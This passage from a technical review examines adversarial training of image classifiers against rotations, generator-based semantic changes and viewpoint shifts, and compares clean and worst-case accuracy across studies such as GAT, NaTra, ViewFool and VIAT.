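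Later work supports part of this explanation. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) argues that images pushed far off the manifold distort the boundary between classes, and reports higher clean accuracy when training avoids them. Distance from the manifold may not be the only cause, however. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) attribute part of the drop in clean accuracy to features that are hard to learn under adversarial training, and use ordinarily trained models to help. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports gains in both kinds of accuracy, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) has the same goal. Adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy less than it once did, but researchers still treat the drop as an unsolved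 problem.

### Rotations and translations

When a learned generator makes the training images, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from training on worst cases or from flaws in the images. Rotations and translations avoid this problem because a formula produces them exactly.

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml group images into sets, each containing the slightly rotated versions of one picture. They assume that every image belongs to exactly one set, that all images in a set have the same label probabilities, and that the network is flexible enough to give every image in a set the same output. They prove that, under these assumptions and with unlimited data, a classifier that minimizes the worst-case loss also minimizes the ordinary loss, so there is no trade-off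 between the two.

The proof does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the proof's first assumption fails in their model. An attacker in that model can reach the same list of features from either class, so the list does not belong to a single set. Stutz and colleagues raised a similar objection.

Three studies compared random augmentation with worst-of-10 training on limited data. All used Engstrom and colleagues' range of rotations and shifts and searched a grid for the worst case. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then worst-case accuracy, in percent.

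| Study and images | Ordinary training | Random | Worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, MNIST | 99.31 / 26.02 | 99.53 / 95.79 | 99.48 / 97.32 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 92.62 / 2.80 | 90.02 / 58.90 | 91.34 / 69.17 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 75.96 / 31.42 | 65.96 / 32.90 | 76.14 / 52.76 |
| Yang and colleagues, house numbers | 95.48 / 18.85 | 93.97 / 82.60 | 96.03 / 90.35 |
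| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 92.11 / 9.52 | 89.93 / 58.29 | 91.76 / 71.17 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 / 0.2 | 95.1 / 67.7 | 95.0 / 73.9 |

Worst-of-10 training always had the highest worst-case accuracy, and its clean accuracy was never more than 1.28 points below or 0.55 points above that of ordinary training. The pixel-bounded classifier that Engstrom and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of only 80.21%, more than 12 points below ordinary training. A worst-case search therefore doesn't have to lower clean accuracy much, and the effect depends on what the search is allowed to change.

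Random training often gave lower clean accuracy than training on the worst of ten. The most striking case is ImageNet, where random training lowered clean accuracy by ten points and worst-of-10 training raised it by 0.18. The loss was probably not a fluke of one training run, since a second classifier, trained on a wider range of random changes, had a clean accuracy of 66.19%. Seeing too few upright photographs may account for part of the loss, since the randomly trained network did better on randomly transformed test images (68.60%) than on unmodified ones. It cannot account for all of it, because worst-of-10 training used the same range of angles without this loss. Engstrom and colleagues do not offer another explanation.

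High clean accuracy does not require a search. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for giving different outputs to an image and its transformed version. On house numbers, random training with the penalty reached 96.23% accuracy on clean images and 90.92% in the worst case, while worst-of-10 training with the same penalty reached 96.13% and 92.71%. Without the penalty, random training was about two points less accurate on clean images and eight points less accurate in the worst case. Making better use of random changes can therefore provide much of the apparent advantage of the search. It might also reduce AdvMix's lead over RandMix on ordinary photographs, although AdvMix's lead under the search was far larger than any in these experiments.

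### When to expect a gain or a loss

The clearest requirement for improving accuracy is that the changes preserve the label. Stutz and colleagues repeated their experiment with a single generator for all classes instead of one per class. They reduced the search limit from 0.3 to 0.1, but some altered images still crossed into another class. The improvement disappeared on both FONTS and EMNIST, and accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

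The realism of the training images also matters. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on the images that Song and colleagues had generated from scratch, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MNIST, 1.4 on house numbers and 1.1 on CelebA. Training on their own altered images raised clean accuracy. In a plot of image features extracted by another network, Song's faces lay apart from real faces, while Poursaeed's were mixed in with them. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to this distance. Wrong labels could also have contributed, because Song's search looked for images that a classifier would put in another class.

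Even realistic, correctly labelled examples can increase a model's error when data are limited. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has to learn how strongly two properties affect an outcome. The true weights are 1 for the first property and 0 for the second. With no relevant data, the program sets both weights to 0. It then receives one correct example in which both properties equal 1 and the outcome is 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and the program chooses the smallest pair, which is one half for each. Its error on the first weight falls from 1 to one half, but its error on the second rises from 0 to one half. If the second property's variance among the test cases is more than three times the first's, the average squared error goes up.

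The harm disappears if the extra examples are varied enough to determine every weight. Unlabelled photographs can also help. Raghunathan and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 extra images and added them to robust training. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.3% to 91.8% for pixel-bounded training and from 95.0% to 95.8% for worst-of-10 rotations. The pixel-bounded classifier was still less accurate than an ordinary one trained on the same extra images, which reached 96.4%.

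Network size may explain why the CIFAR-10 results disagree. Engstrom et al. and Yang et al. found that worst-of-10 training slightly lowered clean accuracy, while Raghunathan et al. used a larger network and found a slight gain. A small network that must also recognize tilted cars and frogs may have less capacity left for upright ones. But the studies also differed in other ways, and none varied network size alone.

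Finally, for ordinary accuracy to rise, the variation has to occur in the test photographs. House numbers are often tilted, and Yang and colleagues credit this for the gain in their experiment. Most CIFAR-10 pictures are upright, so resistance to tilting corrects few mistakes on the ordinary test set. The variation should also be rare enough in the training set that ordinary training doesn't teach the classifier to handle it. Suppose 2% of test photographs have unusual lighting and a classifier gets half of these wrong. Correcting all those mistakes would add one percentage point, and a loss of half a point on the other photographs would cancel about half of the gain. Worst-case accuracy can therefore rise by 60 points while clean accuracy barely changes.

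AdvMix's gain of 1.1 to 2.1 points on faces has two possible explanations. Gowal and colleagues suspect that the training and test photographs differ slightly in style. The argument of Stutz and colleagues suggests instead that AdvMix fills gaps in the training set, since any limited sample has few examples of some kinds of face. Their own method had little effect on CelebA, but its generator was poor, and StyleGAN produces much better faces. A gain from filling gaps should shrink as the training set grows, as it did on FONTS, whereas a gain from correcting a difference in style should persist. AdvMix still improved accuracy with 160,000 training photographs, four times the largest set that Stutz and colleagues used. That slightly favours the explanation of Gowal and colleagues, but faces vary more than letters and may simply need more examples. Training AdvMix on subsets of different sizes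 would help to decide between the two explanations.

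## Later training methods that use learned image generators

AdvMix needs a slow inversion of every photograph and varies only colour and fine texture, and its published tests used small pictures of digits and faces. Between 2020 and 2022, six research groups trained classifiers on images from learned generators in ways that avoid at least one of these limits. Most report modest gains on ordinary photographs. They agree much less on whether searching for the worst image works better than changing images at random. Three of the six did not compare the two when they used a generator.

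### Two ways around inversion

Poursaeed and colleagues avoided inversion by starting from generated pictures instead of photographs. Their method, Generative Adversarial Training (GAT), feeds random numbers to StyleGAN, takes the image that comes out, and adjusts the style variables s and the noise variables n behind it. Each step changes the style variables as follows:

$$s \leftarrow s - 0.004\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(f(g(s,n)),\,c)\big)$$

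Here g is the generator, f is the classifier, and c is the class to which the classifier assigned the lowest probability. Each step moves every style variable by 0.004, and the noise variables by a larger amount, in the direction that makes the classifier more likely to predict c. The search ends when the classifier's prediction changes. To avoid unrealistic pictures, training leaves out images that take too many steps, with a threshold of ten.

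GAT does not limit pixel changes, but its ten steps of 0.004 can shift a style variable by at most 0.04, so each altered image stays close to the original in its style variables. Much of the variety in training must therefore come from new random starts and from altering different generator layers at different times.

The tests used LSUN, a large collection of photographs of scenes and objects, and CelebA-HQ, which contains 30,000 high-resolution pictures of faces. One classifier sorted LSUN pictures into ten kinds of scene, and another sorted the faces by gender. A smaller test used CIFAR-10.

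| Images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, GAT | Under the search, ordinary training | Under the search, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| CelebA-HQ gender | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 76.4% |

The ordinary classifiers score zero because the search continues until they fail. An endless search would probably bring GAT's scores close to zero too, so its test must have either stopped early or reused images made to fool the ordinary classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues do not specify which they did for classification. This makes GAT's scores harder to interpret, because reused images would be a much easier test.

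Clean accuracy rises by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Poursaeed and colleagues ruled out the explanation that a short search is too weak to lower it. When they trained on pixel-bounded changes with only two or five steps, clean accuracy on LSUN still fell, to 88.4% and 87.8%. They did not train on unaltered StyleGAN images or on random changes to the same variables, so the gains could come from the extra images rather than the search.

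Poursaeed and colleagues also tested GAT against attacks not used in its training. A spatial attack bends the picture slightly, a recolouring attack shifts its colours, and a perceptual attack limits the change by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of pixel distance. The table gives accuracy on LSUN, with italics marking the attack used to train each classifier.

| Training | Clean | Pixel noise | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
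|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| Pixel noise | 81.2% | *56.7%* | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 3.1% | *66.0%* | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | *60.7%* | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | *30.1%* |

Training on pixel noise, bending or recolouring gave little protection against most other attacks. Only perceptual training came close to GAT. On the three attacks that neither method trained on, GAT averages 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%, and nearly all of that lead comes from recolouring. GAT has a larger lead in clean accuracy, at 17 points. The comparison has no row for an ordinary classifier, so it doesn't show how much of GAT's resistance came from the training.

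The test on photographs from another source gives weaker support. For a classifier trained on LSUN to tell cars from cats, GAT raised accuracy from 94.2% to 94.7% on new LSUN pictures and from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet pictures. The gap between the two collections barely shrank, from 2.8 points to 2.7.

When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on the generated images from Song and colleagues, accuracy on those images rose from between 13% and 16% to about 85%, but clean accuracy fell, as described earlier. A classifier can therefore learn to resist a generator's hardest images while becoming less accurate on real ones.

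A normalizing flow removes the inversion problem in another way. It is a generator built entirely from reversible steps, so it converts a photograph into a latent code and back without any loss. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, used a flow called Glow. If F turns an image x into its code, a flow learns by raising the probability that it gives to the training images:

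$$p(x)=p_z\big(F(x)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first factor is the probability of the code, which follows a simple bell-shaped distribution. The second corrects for how much F stretches or squeezes the space around x. Because the code must keep all the information in the image, it has as many numbers as the image, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

Yüksel and colleagues moved each code by a distance of at most 1, in three gradient steps that raised the classifier's loss. This changed the images by an average ℓ2 distance of 4.6, about nine times the customary limit of 0.5. They also trained a version with random changes to the code. All the CIFAR-10 classifiers below were also trained on the usual random crops and mirror images.

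| Training | All of CIFAR-10 | 5% of CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 64.1% |
| Generators of Stutz and colleagues | 94.2% | 58.9% |
| Mixup | 95.9% | 73.4% |
| Flow, random changes | 96.3% | 70.1% |
| Flow, searched changes | 96.6% | 80.4% |

With the whole training set, random changes provided 1.1 of the 1.4 points gained. With 5% of it (2,500 images), the search added ten points beyond random changes. This fits Stutz and colleagues' argument that such training fills gaps in a small sample.

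The older generators, however, lowered accuracy here. Yüksel and colleagues attribute the drop to approximate encoding and decoding, but the comparison was not quite even. The older generators used settings meant for CelebA and, unlike the flow, had not been trained on cropped or mirrored images. When no method used such images, much of the drop disappeared. On the small training set, the older generators then reached 49.4% accuracy, ordinary training 49.8%, and the searched flow 58.2%.

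Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the flow helps by staying on the image manifold. Yüksel and colleagues trained house-number classifiers on 5% of the available images. Ordinary training gave 81.2% accuracy. Training with searched changes gave 86.9% when the flow had learned from house numbers, but 90.5% when it had learned from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-10 flow could not have learned what a plausible house number looks like. Unless the house-number flow was a poor one, useful variety in the training images seems to matter more than an accurate model of house numbers.

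### Learning one kind of change from examples

StyleGAN and Glow learn whatever variation their training pictures contain. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, instead learned one chosen change at a time, such as snowfall. They used MUNIT, a generator that trains on two sets of photographs, for example street signs in clear weather and street signs in snow. Unlike the method of Wong and Kolter, it needs no pairs that show the same sign in both conditions, and no labels. MUNIT learns to separate a picture's content from the condition in which it appears. The trained function G(x, δ) redraws photograph x in the new condition, where δ is a short list of numbers that sets details such as how heavily it snows.

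In most of their models δ has eight numbers, whereas AdvMix varies thousands. Robey later restated the work in a doctoral thesis and showed the pictures that a grid of δ values produces. In the grid for one learned model, the brightness of the picture visibly changes. A person can check such a grid to see whether the object changes too, which is hardly possible with thousands of numbers.

Robey and colleagues trained classifiers in three ways:

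- **Model-based data augmentation (MDA)** trains on several random versions of each photograph.
- **Model-based robust training (MRT)** draws several random versions and trains on those with the highest loss.
- **Model-based adversarial training (MAT)** follows the gradient of the loss through the values of δ.

The MRT pseudocode adds up the losses over a whole batch of photographs and keeps the set of draws with the highest total, whereas worst-of-ten training on rotations picked the worst version of each photograph. The totals differ little in a large batch, so this selection is weak. That may be why MRT and MDA scored within three points of each other in all 16 tests that compared them on digits, clothing and street signs.

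Robey and colleagues claim gains of 20 to 30 percentage points over state-of-the-art classifiers. Such figures come from experiments like the one on ImageNet-c, a collection of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions. They learned each corruption from images in ten classes, then trained and tested classifiers on 50 other classes. They compared MDA with ordinary training and with AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits.

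| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

MDA's largest gain over ordinary training is 26.1 points, for brightness, and its smallest is 8.9, for contrast. Its lead over AugMix on the first three corruptions means little because AugMix scored below 2%, the accuracy expected from guessing randomly among 50 classes. Something probably went wrong in the comparison. Where AugMix worked, it beat MDA by 4.5 points on fog and lost by 6.5 on frost. MDA also had an advantage over the other two methods because its generator had learned from examples of the same corruption used in the test.

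Other large gains also came from letting the generator learn from unlabelled pictures of the test condition. With these pictures, the best of the three algorithms beat ordinary training, which did not use them, by 12.7 to 40.4 points across seven changes to house numbers and street signs. ADDA, a rival method that also used such pictures, was a weak competitor. It scored far below ordinary training on several of the tests, including snowy signs, where it reached 16.1% and ordinary training reached 52.0%.

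A test with street signs is more convincing because it favoured the competing methods. Its pictures are graded by severity from level 0 (no snow, for example) to level 5 (a blizzard). The generator learned the change from level 0 to level 2 without labels, and MRT then trained on labelled level 0 pictures. Ordinary and pixel-bounded training used labelled pictures from both levels. At level 5, which was not used in training any of them, MRT beat the better of the other two methods by 8.9 points for snow, 16.7 for haze, 10.6 for faded colours and 7.9 for rain.

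A learned change can also carry over to new objects. One generator learned to turn the background of MNIST digits from blue to red. It raised accuracy on K-MNIST, a set of Japanese characters, with the same colour change from 47.9% to 89.3%. Two generators can also work in sequence, for example to make a picture brighter and foggier.

All of these figures are average, not worst-case, accuracies on fixed test pictures. They show that learning a change from examples helps with that change. The main weakness is that somebody has to know in advance that a change, such as snow, will be a problem and must have photographs of it.

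The method in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (2021) needed only the names of the properties that might change. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues made computer-drawn pictures of single blocks and trained a classifier to name each block's colour. The blocks also differed in size, shape, material and position, but training included only some combinations. In the hardest test, the training blocks were all in the upper half of the picture and the test blocks were all in the lower half.

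Their generator was AttGAN, which redraws a picture to match a list of attributes. Their formula for the problem asks for the attributes that raise the classifier's loss most, but the algorithm does something different. It changes the attributes α to α′ by taking 15 steps that lower the quantity

$$\ell_{\text{cls}}-\beta\big(\lambda_1\|z-z'\|^2+\lambda_2\|\alpha-\alpha'\|^2\big)$$

The first term is the classification loss. In the second, z and z′ are the classifier's internal representations of the original and altered pictures. Minimising the expression favours pictures that look new to the classifier but are still labelled correctly. The method therefore searches for novel pictures more than for misclassified ones, and this gives some protection against changing a picture so much that its original label no longer applies.

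Accuracy on the hardest test rose from 59.90% to 69.49%, compared with 65.50% for the best competing method, which changes pixels. On blocks like those in training, it rose from 99.81% to 99.97%. Gokhale and colleagues did not try random attribute changes on the blocks or report a worst-case accuracy.

They also showed that the method can fail when β is large. AttGAN then drew several blocks of different colours in one picture, even though it had been trained only on pictures of single blocks, so the recorded colour was no longer the only right answer. Their other experiments, on moved and rotated digits and on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, changed the pictures with formulas, so those results are not evidence about generators. The main limitation is that the pictures are simple, since editing a single block on a plain background is far easier than editing a street scene.

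### NaTra's reported gains

NaTra, by Wang and colleagues, uses StyleGAN on real photographs but replaces slow inversion with an encoder, a network trained to convert any photograph to a code in one pass. It adjusts the generator to fit the photographs better, combines several codes to rebuild each picture in more detail, and searches for directions in the code that each alter one property, such as the angle of the head. The permitted change grows separately for each photograph until the classifier makes a mistake or the change reaches a cap.

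The tests covered five tasks on CelebA-HQ faces and two on LSUN. In the table, "random" means random noise added to the latent code, and "single code" means NaTra without the step that combines several codes.

| Training | Glasses | Gender | Smiling | Age | Identity | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.82% | 90.32% | 84.16% | 79.76% | 75.87% | 92.36% | 90.10% |
| Pixel-bounded | 95.86% | 91.41% | 84.28% | 79.81% | 75.69% | 92.50% | 91.05% |
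| Random | 97.12% | 91.56% | 86.12% | 81.79% | 76.16% | 93.25% | 90.69% |
| NaTra, single code | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% | 76.21% | 93.03% | 91.76% |
| NaTra | 98.11% | 93.10% | 86.33% | 80.18% | 77.02% | 94.15% | 92.86% |

Wang and colleagues report that NaTra improves on pixel-bounded training by about 8%, but the gains in their tables range from 0.37 points for age to 2.25 points for glasses. They also report an improvement of about 4% over mixup, though the largest difference in the tables is 3.06 points.

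Random noise compares better with NaTra than pixel-bounded training does. It beats NaTra by 1.61 points on age and trails it by only 0.21 points on smiling. NaTra's clearest lead is on cars, where it scores 2.17 points higher.

Wang and colleagues list AdvMix among the methods they compare with, but neither of their tables has a row for it. The first four figures in the single-code row (97.56, 92.29, 85.65 and 79.47) are identical to AdvMix's published accuracies on four CelebA attributes. AdvMix's figures came from a five-layer network and 64-by-64-pixel faces, whereas Wang and colleagues describe experiments with larger networks on CelebA-HQ. AdvMix's 92.29% is for smiling, but NaTra's table lists the same number under gender.

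Until someone explains the match, NaTra's face results cannot count as independent support for this kind of training. The cat and car results do not have this problem. Wang and colleagues describe all the figures as measures of robustness, but none gives accuracy under a search for image changes that cause errors, so the tables do not show NaTra's worst-case accuracy.

### Retuning the generator for each photograph

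ImageNet is harder for generators than faces or scenes because its thousand classes have so little in common. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2022) uses StyleGAN-XL, a version of StyleGAN trained on ImageNet. The method first finds the code that best reproduces a photograph, then keeps that code fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters. The adjustments have to keep the picture close to the photograph, push the classifier towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and lead the networks that StyleGAN-XL uses to tell real images from generated ones to classify the picture as real. The process stops when the picture differs from the photograph by a set amount, based partly on pixel differences and partly on a learned measure of similarity.

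These attacks preserved the image's class fairly well. People named the right class for 90% of the altered pictures, compared with 95% of the real photographs. When Christensen and colleagues used the same generator to run an older attack that searches only the latent code, people named the right class for 12.5% of the results. The user study had only 40 images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that searching only the latent code, which worked well on faces, can easily destroy the object in an ImageNet picture.

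The attack lowered the accuracy of PRIME-ResNet50, a classifier designed to withstand image corruptions, from 77.1% to 57.7%. Christensen and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 50,000 altered training photographs and attacked it again. Accuracy under the attack rose only to 60.2%. With 3,000 test pictures, this gain of 2.5 points is about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent, so it may be real but isn't firmly established. The comparison includes neither accuracy on unmodified photographs after fine-tuning nor a version with random changes.

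Computation is an obstacle because each altered picture takes about five minutes to make, so one processor would need about 174 days to make 50,000. Each picture also targets the classifier as it was before fine-tuning, whereas proper adversarial training would have to make new pictures as the classifier changes. The gain may therefore be small because a single round of fine-tuning is not enough, rather than because classifiers cannot learn to resist such changes.

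### Work in 2025 and 2026

More recent work on latent codes seems to concentrate on attacks. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks in computer vision, cites about ten attacks that search latent codes or semantic attributes, but only a few related training methods. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent codes of Stable Diffusion's VAE for images that fool one classifier, with the aim of fooling others too. It does not train a classifier to resist these images.

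*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) uses generated images to defend an existing classifier instead of introducing a new training method. It combines the classifier's answers across generated views of the same object in a radar image. The paper reports higher accuracy on unmodified images, under pixel attacks, and under attacks that imitate physically possible radar reflections. It also finds the generated views more effective than the same number of noisy copies, which randomized smoothing uses, though the views take more computation. Newer training methods mostly use diffusion models, which a later section covers.

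### Which results repeat

The most consistent finding is that training on realistic worst cases need not lower clean accuracy. AdvMix, GAT and the flow all raised it. The main exceptions were the images of Song and colleagues and the older generators on CIFAR-10. The smallest gains could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, GAT's gain of 0.4 points is about one and a half times the standard error, while the flow's gain of 1.4 points is about five times.

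The advantage of searched changes over random ones is much less consistent. The table gives accuracy on test pictures not altered to fool the classifier. For Robey and colleagues, "random" is MDA, "searched" is MAT, and the test pictures differ in brightness from the training pictures.

| Study and test | Ordinary | Random | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvMix, smiling | 90.22% | 90.36% | 92.29% |
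| Wang and colleagues, age | 79.76% | 81.79% | 80.18% |
| Yüksel and colleagues, all of CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Yüksel and colleagues, 5% of CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| Robey and colleagues, house numbers | 30.5% | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Robey and colleagues, street signs | 40.3% | 48.3% | 64.8% |

In the 16 tests by Robey and colleagues mentioned above, the gradient search beat random changes five times, lost ten times and tied once. This is likely because δ has only eight numbers, which a few random draws cover far better than they would cover thousands, leaving fewer rare cases for a search to find. MAT also starts every search from the same point and trains on one altered picture per photograph, while MDA trains on several different ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the search won by 16.5 points on street signs with the same kind of generator.

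Even under attack, the benefit of training on searched changes rather than random ones varies widely between generators. Random changes gave hardly any protection against AdvMix's search, but they gave about 70% as much protection as searched changes against the flow's search. In that test, Yüksel and colleagues measured an accuracy of 58.8% with ordinary training, 71.2% with random changes and 76.4% with searched ones.

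The studies' results also differ on pixel-bounded training, which helped against AdvMix's search but hurt against the flow's. Under the flow's search, the pixel-trained classifier had 36.2% accuracy, 22.6 points less than the ordinary one. Part of that gap came from its lower clean accuracy, 86.3% compared with 95.2%, but the attack also lowered its accuracy more, by 50 points compared with 36. Christensen and colleagues saw a smaller effect in the same direction, with accuracy under their attack falling from 57.7% to 51.2% after fine-tuning on pixel attacks. Their fine-tuning hardly improved resistance to pixel attacks, so it is a weak test of what full pixel-bounded training would do.

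## Training against changes of viewpoint

Walking around a parked car changes nearly every pixel of its picture but not what the object is. Three angles and three distances describe the change exactly by specifying the camera's position and orientation, whereas AdvMix searches thousands of numbers with no predefined meaning. Viewpoint is an unusually clean test of training against large variations because a search can cover six numbers fairly thoroughly and the object stays the same by construction, though some views may show too little of it for anyone to identify.

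### How often unusual poses fool a classifier

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, each from a different ImageNet class that might appear in traffic, such as school bus or traffic light. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled 83.23% of the renderings from common angles, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs, so the renderings themselves were not hard to classify. They then rotated each object randomly about all three axes and placed it at a random position in the frame, and Inception-v3's accuracy on the median object was 3.09%.

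That figure overstates the practical problem, because the random poses include upside-down buses and distant objects that look small. A more informative test started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one setting at a time. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees was typically enough to cause an error. Lighting mattered much less, and accuracy usually differed by only two or three points between bright, medium and dark scenes. Balls, which look much the same from every side, were far easier for the classifier.

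Alcorn and colleagues also tried adversarial training with AlexNet, an older network. Its median error on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. With only one training object per class, the network had apparently learned how those particular objects look from every side rather than how, for example, buses look in general. The experiment is another partial exception to the 2019 statement by Gowal and colleagues, because it showed robustness to large changes of pose, but only for the training objects and random poses.

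### Searching for bad viewpoints of real objects

A 3D model of a bus is not a real bus. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, worked from photographs instead, using a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a small network trained on many pictures of one object, taken from known camera positions. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it outputs a colour c and a density τ, which measures how strongly the point blocks light. To draw a new view, a program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours at N points along it:

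$$\hat{C}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i\,\big(1-e^{-\tau_i\delta_i}\big)\,c_i,\qquad T_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\tau_j\delta_j\Big)$$

Here δ is the distance between neighbouring points, and T is the share of light that gets past the points in front, so near surfaces hide far ones.

ViewFool looks for a whole distribution p of bad viewpoints v, not a single one:

$$\max_{p(v)}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

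R(v) is the image rendered from viewpoint v, and the entropy H is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out. Dong and colleagues wanted the viewpoints spread out because nobody can hold a camera at exactly the chosen position, and because a flaw in one NeRF image might fool the classifier by itself but is unlikely to do so across a range of viewpoints.

Computing exact gradients through the renderer would have required more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for one small picture. The search instead tries 50 viewpoints at a time, shifts the distribution towards those with high loss, and repeats this 100 times. It does not use the classifier's gradients, so uninformative gradients alone cannot make it fail, as they might have with AdvMix.

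On 100 synthetic objects, ResNet-50 was fooled by 54% of random viewpoints and by 89% of viewpoints drawn from the distribution ViewFool found for each object. At the centre of each distribution, the NeRF's image fooled the network for 98 objects, and an image rendered from the original 3D model fooled it for 91. Flaws in the NeRF therefore explain only a small part of the failures.

Dong and colleagues then photographed eight real objects with a phone, ran the search, and filmed each object from around the viewpoint it found. ResNet-50 mislabelled 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects. It always labelled the eighth, an orange, correctly.

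### Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training

ViewFool took hours per object, too slow for repeated use in training. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, made the search faster and built a training method, VIAT, around it. They collected 1,000 synthetic objects, ten from each of 100 ImageNet classes, and used nine from each class for training and one for testing. VIAT works as follows:

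1. Train a fast kind of NeRF on pictures of each object.
2. For each object, search for a mixture of 15 bell-shaped clusters of bad viewpoints. A single cluster, as in ViewFool, covers only one of the several regions where a classifier tends to fail.
3. In each later pass through the training data, update the mixture for only one randomly chosen object per class.
4. Draw viewpoints for each object, half the time from its own mixture and half the time from that of another object in its class.
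5. Render the objects from those viewpoints, mix the pictures with ordinary photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32, and train the classifier on both.

Step 4 relies on the observation that different sofas, for example, tend to fool a classifier from similar angles. Without sharing, the mixtures became less varied late in training, and the classifier overfitted to them. The whole problem is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{p_i(v)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\,L\big(f_\theta(R_i(v)),y_i\big)+\lambda H(p_i)\Big]$$

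where i runs over the objects. The training therefore minimizes the average loss over a range of bad viewpoints, not the loss at the single worst one.

The table compares VIAT with ordinary training and with training that adds renderings from common or random viewpoints. "Searched" is accuracy on viewpoints drawn from the mixtures that the search found for the test objects. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50.

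| Training | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, searched | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Common viewpoints | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Random viewpoints | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Training on random viewpoints provided 48% of VIAT's gain for ResNet-50 and 71% for ViT-B/16, whereas training on random recolouring gave almost no protection against AdvMix's search. A viewpoint is described by only six numbers, so random draws reach many of the regions where the classifier fails. VIAT's search still added 26 points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16, a large difference even for a test with only 100 objects. VIAT also generalized to new objects of the same classes much better than the training of Alcorn and colleagues, perhaps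 because it used nine objects per class instead of one.

These percentages are averages over draws from a bad region, not worst-case accuracies in the sense used so far. An object counts as partly right if some of those draws are labelled correctly, so the share of objects with no failing viewpoint would be lower. Ruan and colleagues do not report the trained classifiers' accuracy on random viewpoints. An ordinary ResNet-50 was about 36% accurate on them.

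*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, casts some doubt on the ResNet-50 result. It reports tests on ImageNet-V+, 100,000 renderings from viewpoints chosen to fool an ordinary ViT-B/16. The VIAT-trained ResNet-50 labelled only 31.28% of them correctly, about half its score in the table. Renderings chosen to fool a different network should have been easier for it than those chosen to fool it directly, especially as ImageNet-V+ uses the same 1,000 objects, most of which were in VIAT's training set. Either the search against the trained ResNet-50 missed many viewpoints that fool it, or the two tests differ in some other way, such as the number of possible labels. The VIAT-trained ViT-B/16 labelled 75.49% correctly, compared with 11.80% for an ordinary one.

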